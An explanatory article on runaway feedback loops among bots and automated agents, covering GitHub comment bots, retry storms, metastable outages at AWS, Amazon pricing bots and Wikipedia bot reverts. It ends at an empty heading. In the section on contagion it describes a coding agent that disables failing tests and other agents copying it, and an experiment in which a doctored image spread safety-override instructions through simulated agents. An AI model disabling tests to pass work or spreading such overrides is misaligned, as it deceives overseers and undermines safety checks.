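# Runaway feedback loops between automated agents that share an environment

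## Bots, triggers and shared environments

A runaway feedback loop between automated agents is a chain of actions in which programs keep triggering each other until something outside the chain stops them. It usually starts with an ordinary event, such as a comment, a small price change or an edit to an encyclopedia article, and every program in it may be working as designed. Such loops have occurred among the programs that tidy Wikipedia, on stock exchanges, in software projects and, more recently, among agents that run on large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots.

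An agent, or bot, is a program that acts on an environment without a person approving each action. *The Present and Future of Bots in Software Engineering* (Shihab, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) describes bots in that field as applications that run automated tasks in response to events or messages. Some agents follow fixed rules, such as adding a label to any new bug report that lacks one. In a language-model agent, a large language model chooses the next action and carries it out with tools such as a command line or a file editor. According to *AIDev* (2026), a study of coding agents, rule-based bots react to well-defined triggers, keep to a narrow job and post templated text, while developers use language models for larger and more complex changes.

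Software projects are the easiest place to watch agents at work, because much of the activity there is publicly recorded. A repository stores a project's code and its history. On GitHub, which hosts repositories, people discuss problems in threads called issues and propose changes as pull requests. Someone with permission then merges each pull request into the code or rejects it. Bots do a good deal of this work. *When Bots Join the Team* (2026) found 657,115 pairings of a repository with a bot in GitHub's public archive for 2016 to 2025. *Source Code Hotspots* (2026) studied the places in code that are edited repeatedly. Only 23 of the committers were bots, under 3% of the total, but they made about 74% of the 20,690 commits (saved changes) in the analysis. Hotspots attract repetitive edits, so bots' share of commits across whole projects is probably lower.

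The examples use an invented repository called *tides*, a small program that computes tide tables. A few volunteers and five agents maintain it.

- A continuous-integration (CI) job builds the program and tests it whenever someone commits a change.
- A fixer reads the failed tests and proposes a repair.
- A reviewer comments on pull requests.
- A dependency updater watches the outside libraries that *tides* relies on and opens a pull request when a newer version comes out.
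- An issue labeller sorts new issues with tags such as "bug".

Any of these can be a language-model agent, though most updaters and labellers follow simple rules. The best-known updater is Dependabot. People put up with bots like it because they help keep software up to date. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Mirhosseini and Parnin that projects with automated pull requests updated their libraries 1.6 times as often as projects without notification tools, though maintainers merged only about a third of those pull requests. Outside code repositories, wiki bots revert vandalism and repair links, and trading programs place and cancel orders as prices move.

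### From one comment to the next

A trigger is an event that starts an agent's run, such as a new comment, a failed test or a price change. GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows* lists dozens for repositories. Creating, editing and deleting a comment can each start a run, as can adding and removing a label.

Suppose the volunteers add a sixth agent to *tides*, a helper that answers comments with a link to the manual. Ana, who sails, writes under an issue that the table for her harbour is an hour off. Then:

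1. GitHub stores Ana's comment and registers an event, "issue comment, created".
2. The helper's owner has subscribed to events of that type. GitHub therefore sends a request over the web to an address that the owner supplied, with data about the event. GitHub's *About webhooks* explains this arrangement, the webhook, as the alternative to polling, in which a program keeps asking whether anything is new.
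3. The server at that address starts a job, which reads the comment and composes an answer.
4. The job sends the answer back to GitHub, and it appears below Ana's comment.

*TagDebt* (2026) describes a real bot with this design, which helps developers track shortcuts in their code that will create work later. A new issue or comment triggers a webhook, which notifies the bot's own server. The job can also run on GitHub's machines through GitHub Actions. A workflow file in the repository lists the events that trigger the job, and GitHub starts a fresh virtual machine when one of them occurs.

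The fourth step makes loops possible. The helper's answer is itself a new comment event, so GitHub notifies everything that subscribed to new comments. One write can also start several runs. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* gives the example of a workflow that listens for both new issues and added labels. When someone opens an issue with two labels, three runs start.

### The smallest loop

The helper answers new comments, including its own. After posting a link to the manual, it reads that comment and replies with another link to the manual, which triggers another reply. Ana wrote only one comment, but the thread grows until somebody switches the helper off or the platform starts refusing its posts. GitHub may refuse them, since its *REST API endpoints for issue comments* warns that creating content too quickly may lead to rate limiting.

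A bot can create a feedback loop by triggering itself. In a Hacker News discussion mirrored on frontpage, a commenter explained that this happens when a bot runs on every new comment and responds by posting a comment. The discussion was prompted by bots that kept adding and removing the same label in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI. The commenter had also seen a loop that involved no comments. A job ran on every commit, regenerated a file, and committed the file if it had changed. The file included the time it was generated, so every run led to another commit.

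Programmers know this problem and usually guard against it with a short check. In discord.py's *Quickstart*, the beginner's page of a library for writing chat bots, the sample bot ignores messages from its own account because, as the page explains, the message event fires for every message received. GitHub has built a similar guard into its platform. Each workflow gets a default key, and events that it causes with this key start no further workflow runs, apart from a few exceptions. But GitHub also tells developers who want one workflow to start another that they can bypass the guard by using a personal key. If a job adds a label with a personal key, it starts every workflow set to run when a label is added.

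Developers also leave out guards by accident. Another commenter in the thread that frontpage mirrors described a bot with many separate skills. The developer of a new skill assumes that the layer above filters out the bot's own posts, but that layer leaves the filtering to each skill.

The helper is then repaired so that it ignores its own comments. A company that uses *tides* in its products gets permission to install a second bot, a triager, which answers comments by asking which version the writer has. Like the helper, it ignores only its own comments. When Ana writes again, both bots answer her, and then they answer each other. The helper replies to the triager's question with a link, and the triager replies to the link by asking for a version number. Every round adds two comments. Each comment causes one more (a feedback gain of 1), so the pace stays steady. A gain above 1 would make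 it increase.

Both guards work correctly throughout. A self-check compares a comment's author with the bot's own name, but it has no information about what the comment was answering.

A feedback loop is a chain of triggers in which an agent's action triggers that agent again, directly or through others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the risks that arise when AI agents interact, uses a broader definition in which a system's output becomes part of its input, which can amplify or dampen the system's behaviour. Under either definition, many loops are harmless and some are intended. When a test fails in *tides*, the fixer proposes a repair, the repair starts the CI job, and a second failure would start the fixer again. If the tests pass, the chain ends because there is no failure left to act on.

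### Failures that look like loops

People confuse feedback loops with several other failures that also involve many agents and a lot of unwanted activity. Distinguishing them matters because the remedies differ.

A cascade is a failure that spreads outward and does not return to its source. If the updater moves *tides* to a new version of its date library and that version has a bug, the tide tables come out wrong, and so do a ferry timetable and a sailing website that rely on them. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which damage to a few components of one network has an outsized effect on the systems connected to it. The damage may be far greater than two hundred silly comments, but nothing that happens at the ferry company starts the updater again, and going back to the old library removes the source of the problem. Deleting Ana's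 comment would not stop the helper and the triager, because they are now answering each other.

In contagion, agents copy a behaviour. Suppose a test keeps failing, so the fixer switches it off and leaves a note that the test is unreliable. Other coding agents that work on *tides* read the note and start switching off tests of their own. Each agent only has to pick up the habit once, and the fixer doesn't have to react to any of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an extreme case from a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues. They put one doctored image into a simulated network of up to a million agents, and instructions that override a model's safety training spread from it through the agents' routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to reach the entire network grew only with the logarithm of its size.

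A race happens when two or more runs act on the same stale reading. Suppose the labeller also posts a welcome message if it doesn't find one already there, and one issue with two labels starts three runs. If all three check before any has posted, Ana gets three welcomes. This resembles the start of a loop, but the messages stop there because no welcome caused another.

Deadlock and livelock are older terms, from the study of programs that do several things at once. Oracle's tutorial for the programming language Java defines deadlock as two or more threads (parallel strands of a program) waiting for each other forever. In *tides*, one person sets the reviewer to begin only after the tests pass. Another, to save machine time, sets the CI job to begin only after the reviewer approves. Neither can start, so the pull request is stuck. According to tianpan.co's *The Agent That Deadlocked Waiting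 on Another Agent* (2026), language-model agents seldom wait for a lock on a file or database and more often wait for a piece of context, a decision or a turn in the conversation. The blog post also restates the four classic conditions that must all hold for a deadlock: only one agent can have a given thing at a time, each keeps what it has while it waits, nobody can take it away, and the waits form a circle.

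Livelocked agents keep acting in response to each other but make no net progress. Oracle compares them to two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Suppose the reviewer in *tides* objects that a function is too long. The fixer splits it in two, the reviewer objects that the code is now scattered, and the fixer joins the halves. Every round adds a commit, and every second round returns the code to where it was. According to tianpan.co, livelock is harder to debug than deadlock because the system looks busy. With language models it also costs money, since providers charge by the amount of text.

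Real repositories contain something that at least resembles this. In *Source Code Hotspots*, bots made 46% of the commits in a category of repeated edits called "Formatting Ping-Pong". The percentage alone does not show how often a bot was undoing another bot's work rather than a person's.

Livelock overlaps with the feedback loop, but "loop" describes the path of the triggers, while "livelock" describes the lack of results. The helper and the triager are in both. If the fixer and the CI job work through twelve broken tests, one per round, they are in a loop but make progress every time. Two trading programs that drive a price up by reacting to each other are also in a loop, though the price ends up far from where it began.

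### Strangers who share a page

A shared environment is a place that several agents read from and write to, such as a repository, a wiki, a market or a chat channel. It lets agents affect each other without any direct connection. The helper and the triager are linked only because each reads the thread the other writes in. The helper's code doesn't mention the triager, and its owner may never have heard of the company that runs the triager. The two never agreed on how their programs should behave together.

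This makes the fault hard to find in advance. The helper passes when its owner tests it in an empty repository, and so does the triager. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the general point that a system may work as intended when evaluated alone and still contribute to serious harm across a network. The number of combinations also rises faster than the number of agents. *Tides* now has seven agents, which makes 21 pairs. An eighth would add seven more pairs, but whoever installs it will probably test it alone.

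A repository has a maintainer who must approve each installation and could list them all, but e-mail has nobody in that role. One contributor to the discussion that frontpage mirrors recalled a customer who wrote to a company's helpdesk and copied in their own IT department's support address. The helpdesk's system acknowledged the request in a new message, and the customer's system acknowledged that message with another. The two systems kept replying to each other for about an hour, creating a few hundred tickets, before anyone stopped them. Markets are open in the same way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how, in 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon adjusted their prices in response to each other until both were offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

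## What makes a feedback loop run away

Two numbers largely determine how a feedback loop develops. The gain, g, is the average number of actions that one action causes in the next round. In *tides*, the helper and the triager each reply once to every comment the other posts, so the gain is 1. The delay is the time between an action and the actions it causes. If a bot needs ten seconds to start up, read the thread and post, the delay is ten seconds.

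Many loops have a gain below 1. Suppose the two bots skip one comment in ten because it contains none of the words they look for, so that g = 0.9. One starting comment then causes 0.9 comments on average in the first round, 0.81 in the second and 0.729 in the third. The expected total is 1 + g + g² + g³ and so on. There is a short way to add this up. Everything after the starting comment consists of g new comments on average, and each of those starts a chain with the same expected total, T. So T = 1 + gT, which gives

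T = 1 / (1 − g).

The average chain is 2 actions long at a gain of 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99. The effect of the last increase is easy to underestimate, because a bot that skips one comment in a hundred seems to behave much like one that skips one in ten, but its chains are ten times as long.

At a gain of 1, every round is as big as the one before, so the total has no limit and the formula divides by zero. With ten-second rounds, one chain adds 360 comments an hour, or 8,640 a day. The two support desks that kept acknowledging each other's messages were probably in this state. A gain of exactly 1 is easily disturbed, though. If one reply in a thousand fails for some unrelated reason, the gain falls to 0.999 and the average chain ends after 1,000 comments, or a little under three hours.

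When the gain g is above 1, one action leads to gⁿ actions in round n, and the delay between rounds matters as much as the gain. A loop with a gain of 10 and ten-minute rounds takes an hour to reach a million actions per round, while one with a gain of 1.2 and one-second rounds takes 76 seconds.

### Three bots in one thread

If n bots each answer every message except their own, each of their messages gets n − 1 answers, so g = n − 1. With two bots, g = 1, and they answer each other for ever. Suppose a volunteer adds a third bot to *tides*, a translator that posts a French version of every comment it didn't write. Now g = 2. When the helper posts a link, the triager replies with a question and the translator posts a translation, and each of those comments gets two more in response.

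After one bot comments, the next four rounds contain 2, 4, 8 and 16 comments. The tenth round has 1,024, and the twentieth, 200 seconds after the start, has 1,048,576. With a fourth bot, the number would triple each round and pass a million in the thirteenth.

The doubling appears only when all three bots are in the same thread. Any two of them produce a steady loop with a gain of 1, so testing the bots in pairs would not have revealed it.

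### Full queues

In practice, the system reaches a capacity limit long before the twentieth round. Suppose the three bots run on one server that can finish five jobs a second. The sixth round, with 64 comments in ten seconds, already exceeds that. From then on, the thread grows at a steady five comments a second, or 18,000 an hour.

But each comment still triggers two jobs. Ten jobs join the queue every second and five leave it, so after an hour about 18,000 are waiting. Anyone watching only the thread will see comments arrive at a constant rate and may mistake this for a loop with a gain of 1. If the owner then stops the bots from reading new comments, they will keep posting for another hour unless somebody also empties the queue.

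The effect of a quota depends on what the bots do with refused posts. Say the platform accepts 500 comments an hour. If the bots discard the comments it refuses, the chain may well die, since no new comments appear for them to answer. If they save the refused comments and send them again, the loop only pauses until the next hour. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes a similar result for programs that wait longer after each failed request, up to a maximum. Eventually they all retry constantly at the capped rate.

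### A book for $23.7 million

In some loops the number of messages stays flat while a value carried in them grows. The Amazon textbook is the best example, because the biologist Michael Eisen recorded the prices as it happened. Eisen (2011) recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that a researcher in his lab wanted a copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91.

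Eisen worked out the rules by repeatedly reloading the page. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The first rule makes sense because it made profnath slightly cheaper than any other seller. For the second, Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book, relied on its better reputation to attract a buyer, and needed a margin to cover buying a copy elsewhere.

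One full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, an increase of about 27%. The price therefore doubled in just under three days. The recorded figures fit this remarkably well:

- Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the dearer copy's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95, which is 1.270589 times the cheaper one.
- Two rounds from there lead to about $3,536,675. Eisen saw $3,536,675.57 at the end of the second day.
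- Eight more rounds lead to about $23,698,700, within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011.

Starting at $20, the price would take 59 rounds to reach the peak under the same rules, or about two months at one round a day.

Eisen pointed out that the price spirals upwards only if the product of the two factors exceeds 1. If bordeebook's markup had been below about 0.17%, the price would have fallen slowly. Throughout the climb, each program changed its price once a day, so the loop had a gain of 1 measured in messages and 1.27 measured in dollars, and an alarm that counted price changes would not have gone off.

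According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath eventually noticed. Its price dropped to $106.23 on 19 April, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.2706 times as much. So bordeebook's rule was apparently still running, and the spiral had stopped because profnath stepped in. If profnath had switched its old rule back on, the price could have returned to its peak in 51 rounds.

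### When the first cause has gone

People could stop the price spiral without knowing what had started it. It helps to separate the first cause of a failure from the sustaining loop, the feedback that keeps the failure going.

Engineers who run large computing services use the term "metastable failures" for failures that outlast the event that triggered them. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), by Bronson and colleagues, introduced a framework for these failures based on years of operating such systems. They treat the loop that sustains the failure as its root cause, since many different events can push a system into the same loop. Brooker (2021) considers that point uncontroversial in a blog post about the paper. An expert quoted in the University of New Hampshire's *A UNH Expert Weighs In on the Amazon Web Services Outage* compares these systems to an upright cereal box,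 which a small jolt can knock over but which takes much more effort to stand back up.

A sensible design can end up in this position, for example when a service relies on a cache. A cache keeps copies of common answers so that a slower database doesn't have to look them up each time. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the service can handle 3,000. But if the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 go to the database, ten times what it can handle. The requests time out, so no answers come back to refill the cache, and the database stays overloaded even though the cache is working again. Operators accept the risk because the alternative is to pay for a much bigger database that sits mostly idle.

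Huang and colleagues also tried to find out how common such failures are. They searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 cases, then added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. Over a decade, at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, were of this kind. Outages of four to ten hours were the most common, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. About 45% of the initial causes were engineers' errors or hidden bugs, and about 35% of the incidents involved a sudden rise in load.

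These numbers are somewhat uncertain because the reports were often vague, and the researchers marked several cases as only plausible. Companies also publish reports mainly on their worst outages, so 4 in 15 doesn't show how often ordinary faults turn out this way. The more useful finding here is that programs repeating their failed requests kept over half of the failures going.

### How retries multiply

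Repeating a failed request usually makes sense. If a server drops one request in a hundred at random, a second attempt will almost always succeed, and the extra load is tiny. But when requests fail because the server is overloaded, every retry adds to the overload.

Retries add more load when several layers of a system each retry, because the attempts multiply. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping services running, gives the example of a web page that calls a front-end server, which calls a back-end server, which calls a database. If the database keeps refusing a request, the back end tries four times and then reports a failure. The front end counts that as one failed attempt and tries again, which causes four more database requests. If the page, front end and back end each make four attempts, one click can send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to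 the database. Amazon Builders' Library describes a five-layer case with three attempts per layer, which produces 243 requests.

The full 64 occur only if every attempt fails. If attempts fail independently with probability p, each one leads to another with probability p, so p acts as the gain and the expected number of attempts is close to 1/(1 − p). At a failure rate of 10% that is 1.1 requests per click, and at 50% it is 2. A design can therefore work well for years and then collapse, because the multiplier stays close to 1 when failures are rare and approaches its maximum when the database is least able to handle the extra requests.

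Huang and colleagues derive a safety margin from this. A service can't get stuck in such a failure if its normal load is below its capacity divided by the largest possible multiplier. With at most two retries per request, the work can triple, so the service is safe below a third of its capacity. By the same rule, a database at the bottom of the three layers would be safe only below 1.6%. A service above the limit won't necessarily fail. Almost everyone runs above it, and whether a service then fails depends largely on how big a disturbance is and how long it lasts.

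Demand only slightly above capacity can start a feedback loop. Google's chapter gives the example of a server that accepts 10,000 requests a second and refuses the rest, while its clients send 10,100 new requests a second and retry refused ones a second later. The server refuses 100 requests in the first second, 200 in the next, then 300. If refusing a request uses none of the server's capacity, the backlog clears quickly when demand falls.

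Now suppose refusing a request takes half as much work as serving it. Each request over the limit then leads to two refusals on average, its own and one more, because refusing uses up capacity. The table compares a three-second surge to 10,100 new requests a second with a four-second one. After each surge, demand drops to 9,000 a second, comfortably below capacity.

| Second | Refused, three-second surge | Refused, four-second surge |
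|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 600 | 600 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 800 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 6,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 0 | 18,000 |

The server recovers within two seconds after the shorter surge but never recovers after the longer one, and by the ninth second it can't even refuse every request. The tipping point is 2,000 refusals a second. Below that rate, the server has enough spare capacity to absorb retries faster than they multiply.

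So the gain of a loop depends on the conditions its programs run in as well as on the programs themselves. When this server has spare capacity, every request succeeds and causes no retry, so the gain is 0 and a test would not reveal the loop. When the server is overloaded, each additional retry causes two more, so the gain is 2.

If servers crash under the load, demand has to fall much further before the service can recover. In another of Google's examples, a service runs well at 10,000 requests a second and begins to crash at 11,000. Going back to 9,000 will almost certainly not help, because most of the servers are now down or restarting, and the few that come up are immediately overloaded. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, demand would have to drop to about 1,000 requests a second.

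Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a retry loop with a server that handles 35 requests per step against a normal load of 30. Clients retried every four steps. The system recovered from one surge, but after another the backlog kept growing even though demand had returned to 30. The researchers think the usual focus on overload misses the underlying problem, which is that each component's corrective actions disrupt the others. Clients resend requests that go unanswered, and the server answers repeats of requests it has already served, which leaves less time for new ones. In their model, giving original requests priority over retries can remove the failure without reducing demand.

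They also describe a case at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept swinging up and down, which looked nothing like an overload. Huang and colleagues looked for signs of amplified work, and a survey like theirs could easily miss such cases.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

AWS began to fail in its northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025, and the disruption lasted until the following afternoon. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* is detailed enough to show which parts of the disruption involved feedback.

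The DynamoDB failure began with a race condition. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on, and programs find it through DNS, the internet's address directory. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new list of addresses, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, enter these lists in the directory. Each Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the one in use.

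That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked, a second Enactor put a much newer list in place and began deleting old ones. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address and, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new list with its old one. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old list, now in use, and left DynamoDB without any addresses. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another list, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

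The DynamoDB failure was a single collision between two programs followed by an ordinary cascade, not a feedback loop. The damage from the collision persisted and then spread to services that depended on DynamoDB.

The engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began. Then a feedback loop began in EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. A management program in EC2 holds a "lease" on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes with a check that uses DynamoDB. During the outage the leases had gradually expired. Once DynamoDB was back, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before finishing. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue and slowed it further, a process AWS calls "congestive collapse".

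Here, as in the table above, the failure continued after its first cause was gone. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from it. Shortly after four o'clock, engineers began limiting new work and restarting the program's machines, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 the program had all its leases again.

The next delay was probably just a backlog. A system that sends network settings to new virtual machines had several hours of changes to catch up on, and it returned to normal speed at 10:36. Nothing in AWS's account suggests that the delay created more work.

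The failure of the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, is harder to classify. New machines went into service before their network settings had arrived, so they alternately failed and passed their health checks, and the system kept removing them and putting them back. This increased the load on the health-check system and slowed it down, until automatic safeguards took usable capacity out of service. Engineers switched off those safeguards at 9:36, which resolved the connection errors. The failure certainly involved feedback, but the late network settings were still a problem at that point, so it is unclear whether the loop could have continued without them.

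The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and the missing addresses directly caused fewer than three of them. Not all of the remaining time was due to feedback, since the network backlog alone took five hours. But retries are a recurring feature of long outages. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) reports that retries by customers' programs delayed the recovery of Microsoft's Exchange e-mail service after it failed on 12 November 2026, in an outage that lasted almost 18 hours.

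### What an average hides

Gain is an average, and two loops with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose a bot in *tides* runs whenever somebody changes a label. Usually it does nothing, but once in a thousand runs, at random, it re-sorts the archive and relabels 900 old issues. Its gain is 900/1,000 = 0.9, the same as for the bots that skip one comment in ten, and the expected total is again 10 actions.

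Hardly any chain is close to that size, though. In 999 cases out of 1,000, nothing follows the first label. In the remaining case, the first label sets off a re-sort that adds 900 more, each of which could set off another re-sort, and the total averages about 9,000. A maintainer who tried the bot a hundred times would most likely conclude it was harmless.

Chance can also end a loop whose gain is above 1. If each comment has a 50% chance of getting three answers and otherwise gets none, the gain is 1.5. Half of all chains still end at the first comment, and a few more die out in the early rounds. The probability x that a chain ends by itself satisfies x = ½ + ½x³, which gives about 62%. So several quiet trials are weak evidence that a combination of bots is safe.

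Engineers have the same difficulty with measurements from running systems. Google's chapter describes a service that receives 1,000 requests a second, normally answers each in a tenth of a second, and can work on 1,000 at a time. If 5% of requests hang until a 100-second deadline, those requests alone need 5,000 slots, and about 80% of all requests fail. The average response time rises, but it doesn't show that a small group of requests is responsible. The Amazon Builders' Library adds that traffic spikes can be too short to show up in aggregated figures.

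More detailed models can help. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulators and emulated services to predict when a service is at risk. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) uses a probabilistic model to find which queue sizes, request rates and retry rules make a retry storm possible. Both approaches require someone to know which programs are involved and how they react. Learning this takes a lot of work for a single company's service and may be impossible for a public repository or an open market.

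## Bots reverting bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia keeps every version of every page, along with the name of the account that saved it, so anyone can check years later which bots undid each other's work. Two groups of researchers did this in 2017. One concluded that bots were fighting each other, sometimes for years, and the other that they were mostly doing routine maintenance. The groups disagreed largely because a feedback loop and routine maintenance can look the same in the edit history.

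Both groups counted reverts, which are edits that restore a page to exactly the text it had before somebody's edit. Software finds them by computing a fingerprint of each version's text and looking for fingerprints that recur. This works in any language and for millions of edits.

### 105 reverts per bot

*Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes et al., 2017) studied 13 language editions of Wikipedia from its launch in 2001 to 2010 and identified 1,549 bots. Over those ten years, each bot reverted other bots an average of 105 times on the English edition, 24 times on the German edition and 185 times on the Portuguese edition. Human editors on the English edition reverted one another an average of 3 times over the same period.

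An average of 105 reverts in ten years is less than one a month. Bots also edit far more than people do, and the researchers noted that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's. The gap between the Portuguese and German bots disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much each group edited. The Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers worked, nevertheless announced that English bots had undone each other's work at "three times the rate of human reverts". The averages in the paper differ by a factor of 35, and they aren't rates because they don't account for the number of edits made.

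Successive reverts between two bots were typically about a month apart, while the typical gaps between people's reverts were two minutes, a day and a year. Bots also reverted each other more evenly, whereas in most human pairs one person did all the reverting. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that well-meant bots "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because owners build and run their bots without any formal way to coordinate with one another.

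The even balance of reverts between two bots is weaker evidence of a loop than it seems, because the study tracked each pair across all articles together. Suppose one bot undoes another's edit on the page about Estonia in March, and the second bot undoes one of the first bot's edits on the page about Niels Bohr in April. The pair looks balanced, although neither bot was responding to the other. The measure shows that two bots often edit the same material, but it can't show that they are in a loop.

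Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, and the same articles had the most reverts in many languages. In 2013 those links began to move to a central database, Wikidata, so Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote in the same paper that they believed the conflict "no longer occurs today", though much of the press coverage gave a more alarming impression.

### Reverts without a fight

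*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) repeated the study with newer data and examined what the bots were doing. Halfaker had already criticised the original study in *Wikipedia bots fight* (2017), a newsletter review written with Konieczny and Bayer. Geiger and Halfaker each had more than ten years' experience as Wikipedia volunteers, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site. They knew how to interpret the logs but had some reason to defend Wikipedia's way of governing bots. They published their data and code so others could check the results.

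Between 5 and 25 March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on the English edition of Wikipedia. It was removing hidden lists in each article that linked to the same article in other languages. Dozens of bots had maintained these lists for years, but they became redundant once Wikidata held the same links. By a simple count of reverts, this cleanup was the biggest bot fight ever recorded. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied for permission to remove the lists, explained how the bot would first check each article against Wikidata, and got approval from the English edition within two days. He also sought approval from the other editions.

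Addbot removed the links, and no bot put them back. In the terms used for the comment bots in *tides*, the gain was 0. Addbot's run shows that a count of reverts can badly mislead, but it doesn't show that Tsvetkova and colleagues' totals were wrong, because it falls outside the period they studied.

Geiger and Halfaker also traced an example from their opponents' period. Tsvetkova and colleagues had mentioned two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot, in press interviews as a pair in conflict. One of the pages involved was an old title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States:

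1. In July 2008 an editor renamed the article, replacing the hyphen in "Japan-United States relations" with a longer dash. The hyphenated title became a redirect, a page that sends readers on to the article.
2. In February 2009 another editor added spaces around the dash. Now the hyphenated title led to the unspaced title, which led to the article. Wikipedians call this a double redirect, and it causes trouble for readers and for people who use the link data.
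3. Less than five hours later, Xqbot edited the hyphenated page so that it led straight to the spaced title.
4. In September 2009 a third editor removed the spaces again, citing the style manual. This created a new double redirect.
5. DarknessBot edited the hyphenated page so that it led straight to the unspaced title.

The last edit restored the text the page had before Xqbot changed it, so software counts it as one bot reverting another. DarknessBot made 24 more such reverts within a few minutes, on other redirects to the same article. Yet both bots were running the same code for the same purpose.

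One way to tell such a case from a runaway loop is to ask whether the bots would keep changing the page if every person stopped editing. Xqbot and DarknessBot changed it back and forth only because people kept changing their minds about a dash, so without those people they would have had nothing left to fix.

Links between language editions worked in much the same way. When somebody renamed an English article, bots had to update the link to it in every other edition, and if somebody restored the old name, the bots had to change those links back. One disagreement about a title could therefore produce reverts in dozens of languages. This would also explain why the same articles topped the list in so many editions.

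On some pages, bots are supposed to undo each other's edits. Bots that detect vandalism add reports to a page for administrators, the volunteers who can block accounts. Other bots remove each report once an administrator has dealt with it. Geiger and Halfaker counted 54,946 bot-bot reverts on that page.

### From examples to a percentage

Because a few well-chosen examples can't show how common real fights are, Geiger and Halfaker collected all reverts of one bot by another in seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They found 561,936 in articles, between 0.5% and 1% of all bot edits to articles in each language.

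In about 94% of these reverts, the reverted bot did not revert back on the same page. Half of the reverts came at least 62 days after the edit they undid. A long delay makes a fight less likely but doesn't rule one out, since a bot may visit a page only every few weeks. The lack of a return revert is better evidence against a fight, because a feedback loop requires the bots to respond to each other.

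Geiger and Halfaker then used edit summaries, the short notes that accompany edits. English Wikipedia requires its bots to use these to describe what they are doing. The researchers wrote more than 60 patterns to recognise particular jobs, such as "fixing double redirect". They checked random samples of the matching edits, corrected patterns that matched the wrong edits, and went back to the edits that remained unexplained. The table groups their results for four of the seven languages.

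| Type of bot-bot revert to articles | English | German | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links between languages | 49.4% | 95.5% | 79.1% | 94.0% |
| Double redirects | 45.2% | 1.8% | 14.0% | 0.9% |
| Other routine work | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Known fights, "revert" in the summary, or unexplained | 2.9% | 2.6% | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The last row comes to 3.5% across all seven languages. From this, Geiger and Halfaker concluded that at most 4% of bot-bot reverts to articles were conflicts. That limit applies only to the total, and the Spanish and Japanese figures exceed it. Both researchers mainly speak English, and nearly all the conflicts they identified were on the English edition. Some of the unexplained reverts in other languages may be conflicts they couldn't recognise.

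Their best estimate is much lower, about 0.5%. They kept only cases in which the same two bots had more than one revert on a page and each revert came within 180 days of the edit it undid. After they removed routine work, 3,007 reverts remained. By this estimate, conflict accounts for roughly one in every 20,000 to 40,000 bot edits to articles.

The estimate depends on the summaries being accurate, and a faulty bot may describe the job it was meant to do rather than what it did. If the summaries aren't used to exclude routine work, 30,642 reverts meet the conditions on repetition and timing. Even if all of these were part of fights, they would make up only about 5.5% of the total.

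This check would also miss some loops. It leaves out bots that take more than six months to respond to each other, and it relies on a page returning to exactly its earlier text. If a person adds a sentence between two bots' edits, the second bot can undo the first one's change without producing a match. Geiger and Halfaker acknowledge that counting partial reverts might give different proportions.

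Tsvetkova and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, a 2021 student project by Newcomb and Mangane, examined four busy bots on the English edition during three weeks of January 2019 and found no conflict between bots. Two of the bots were mostly reverting themselves, for example by clearing and refilling a table of statistics. The project weakly supports Geiger and Halfaker's reading. It covered only reverts within 24 hours, so it would have missed slower conflicts.

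### Three real loops

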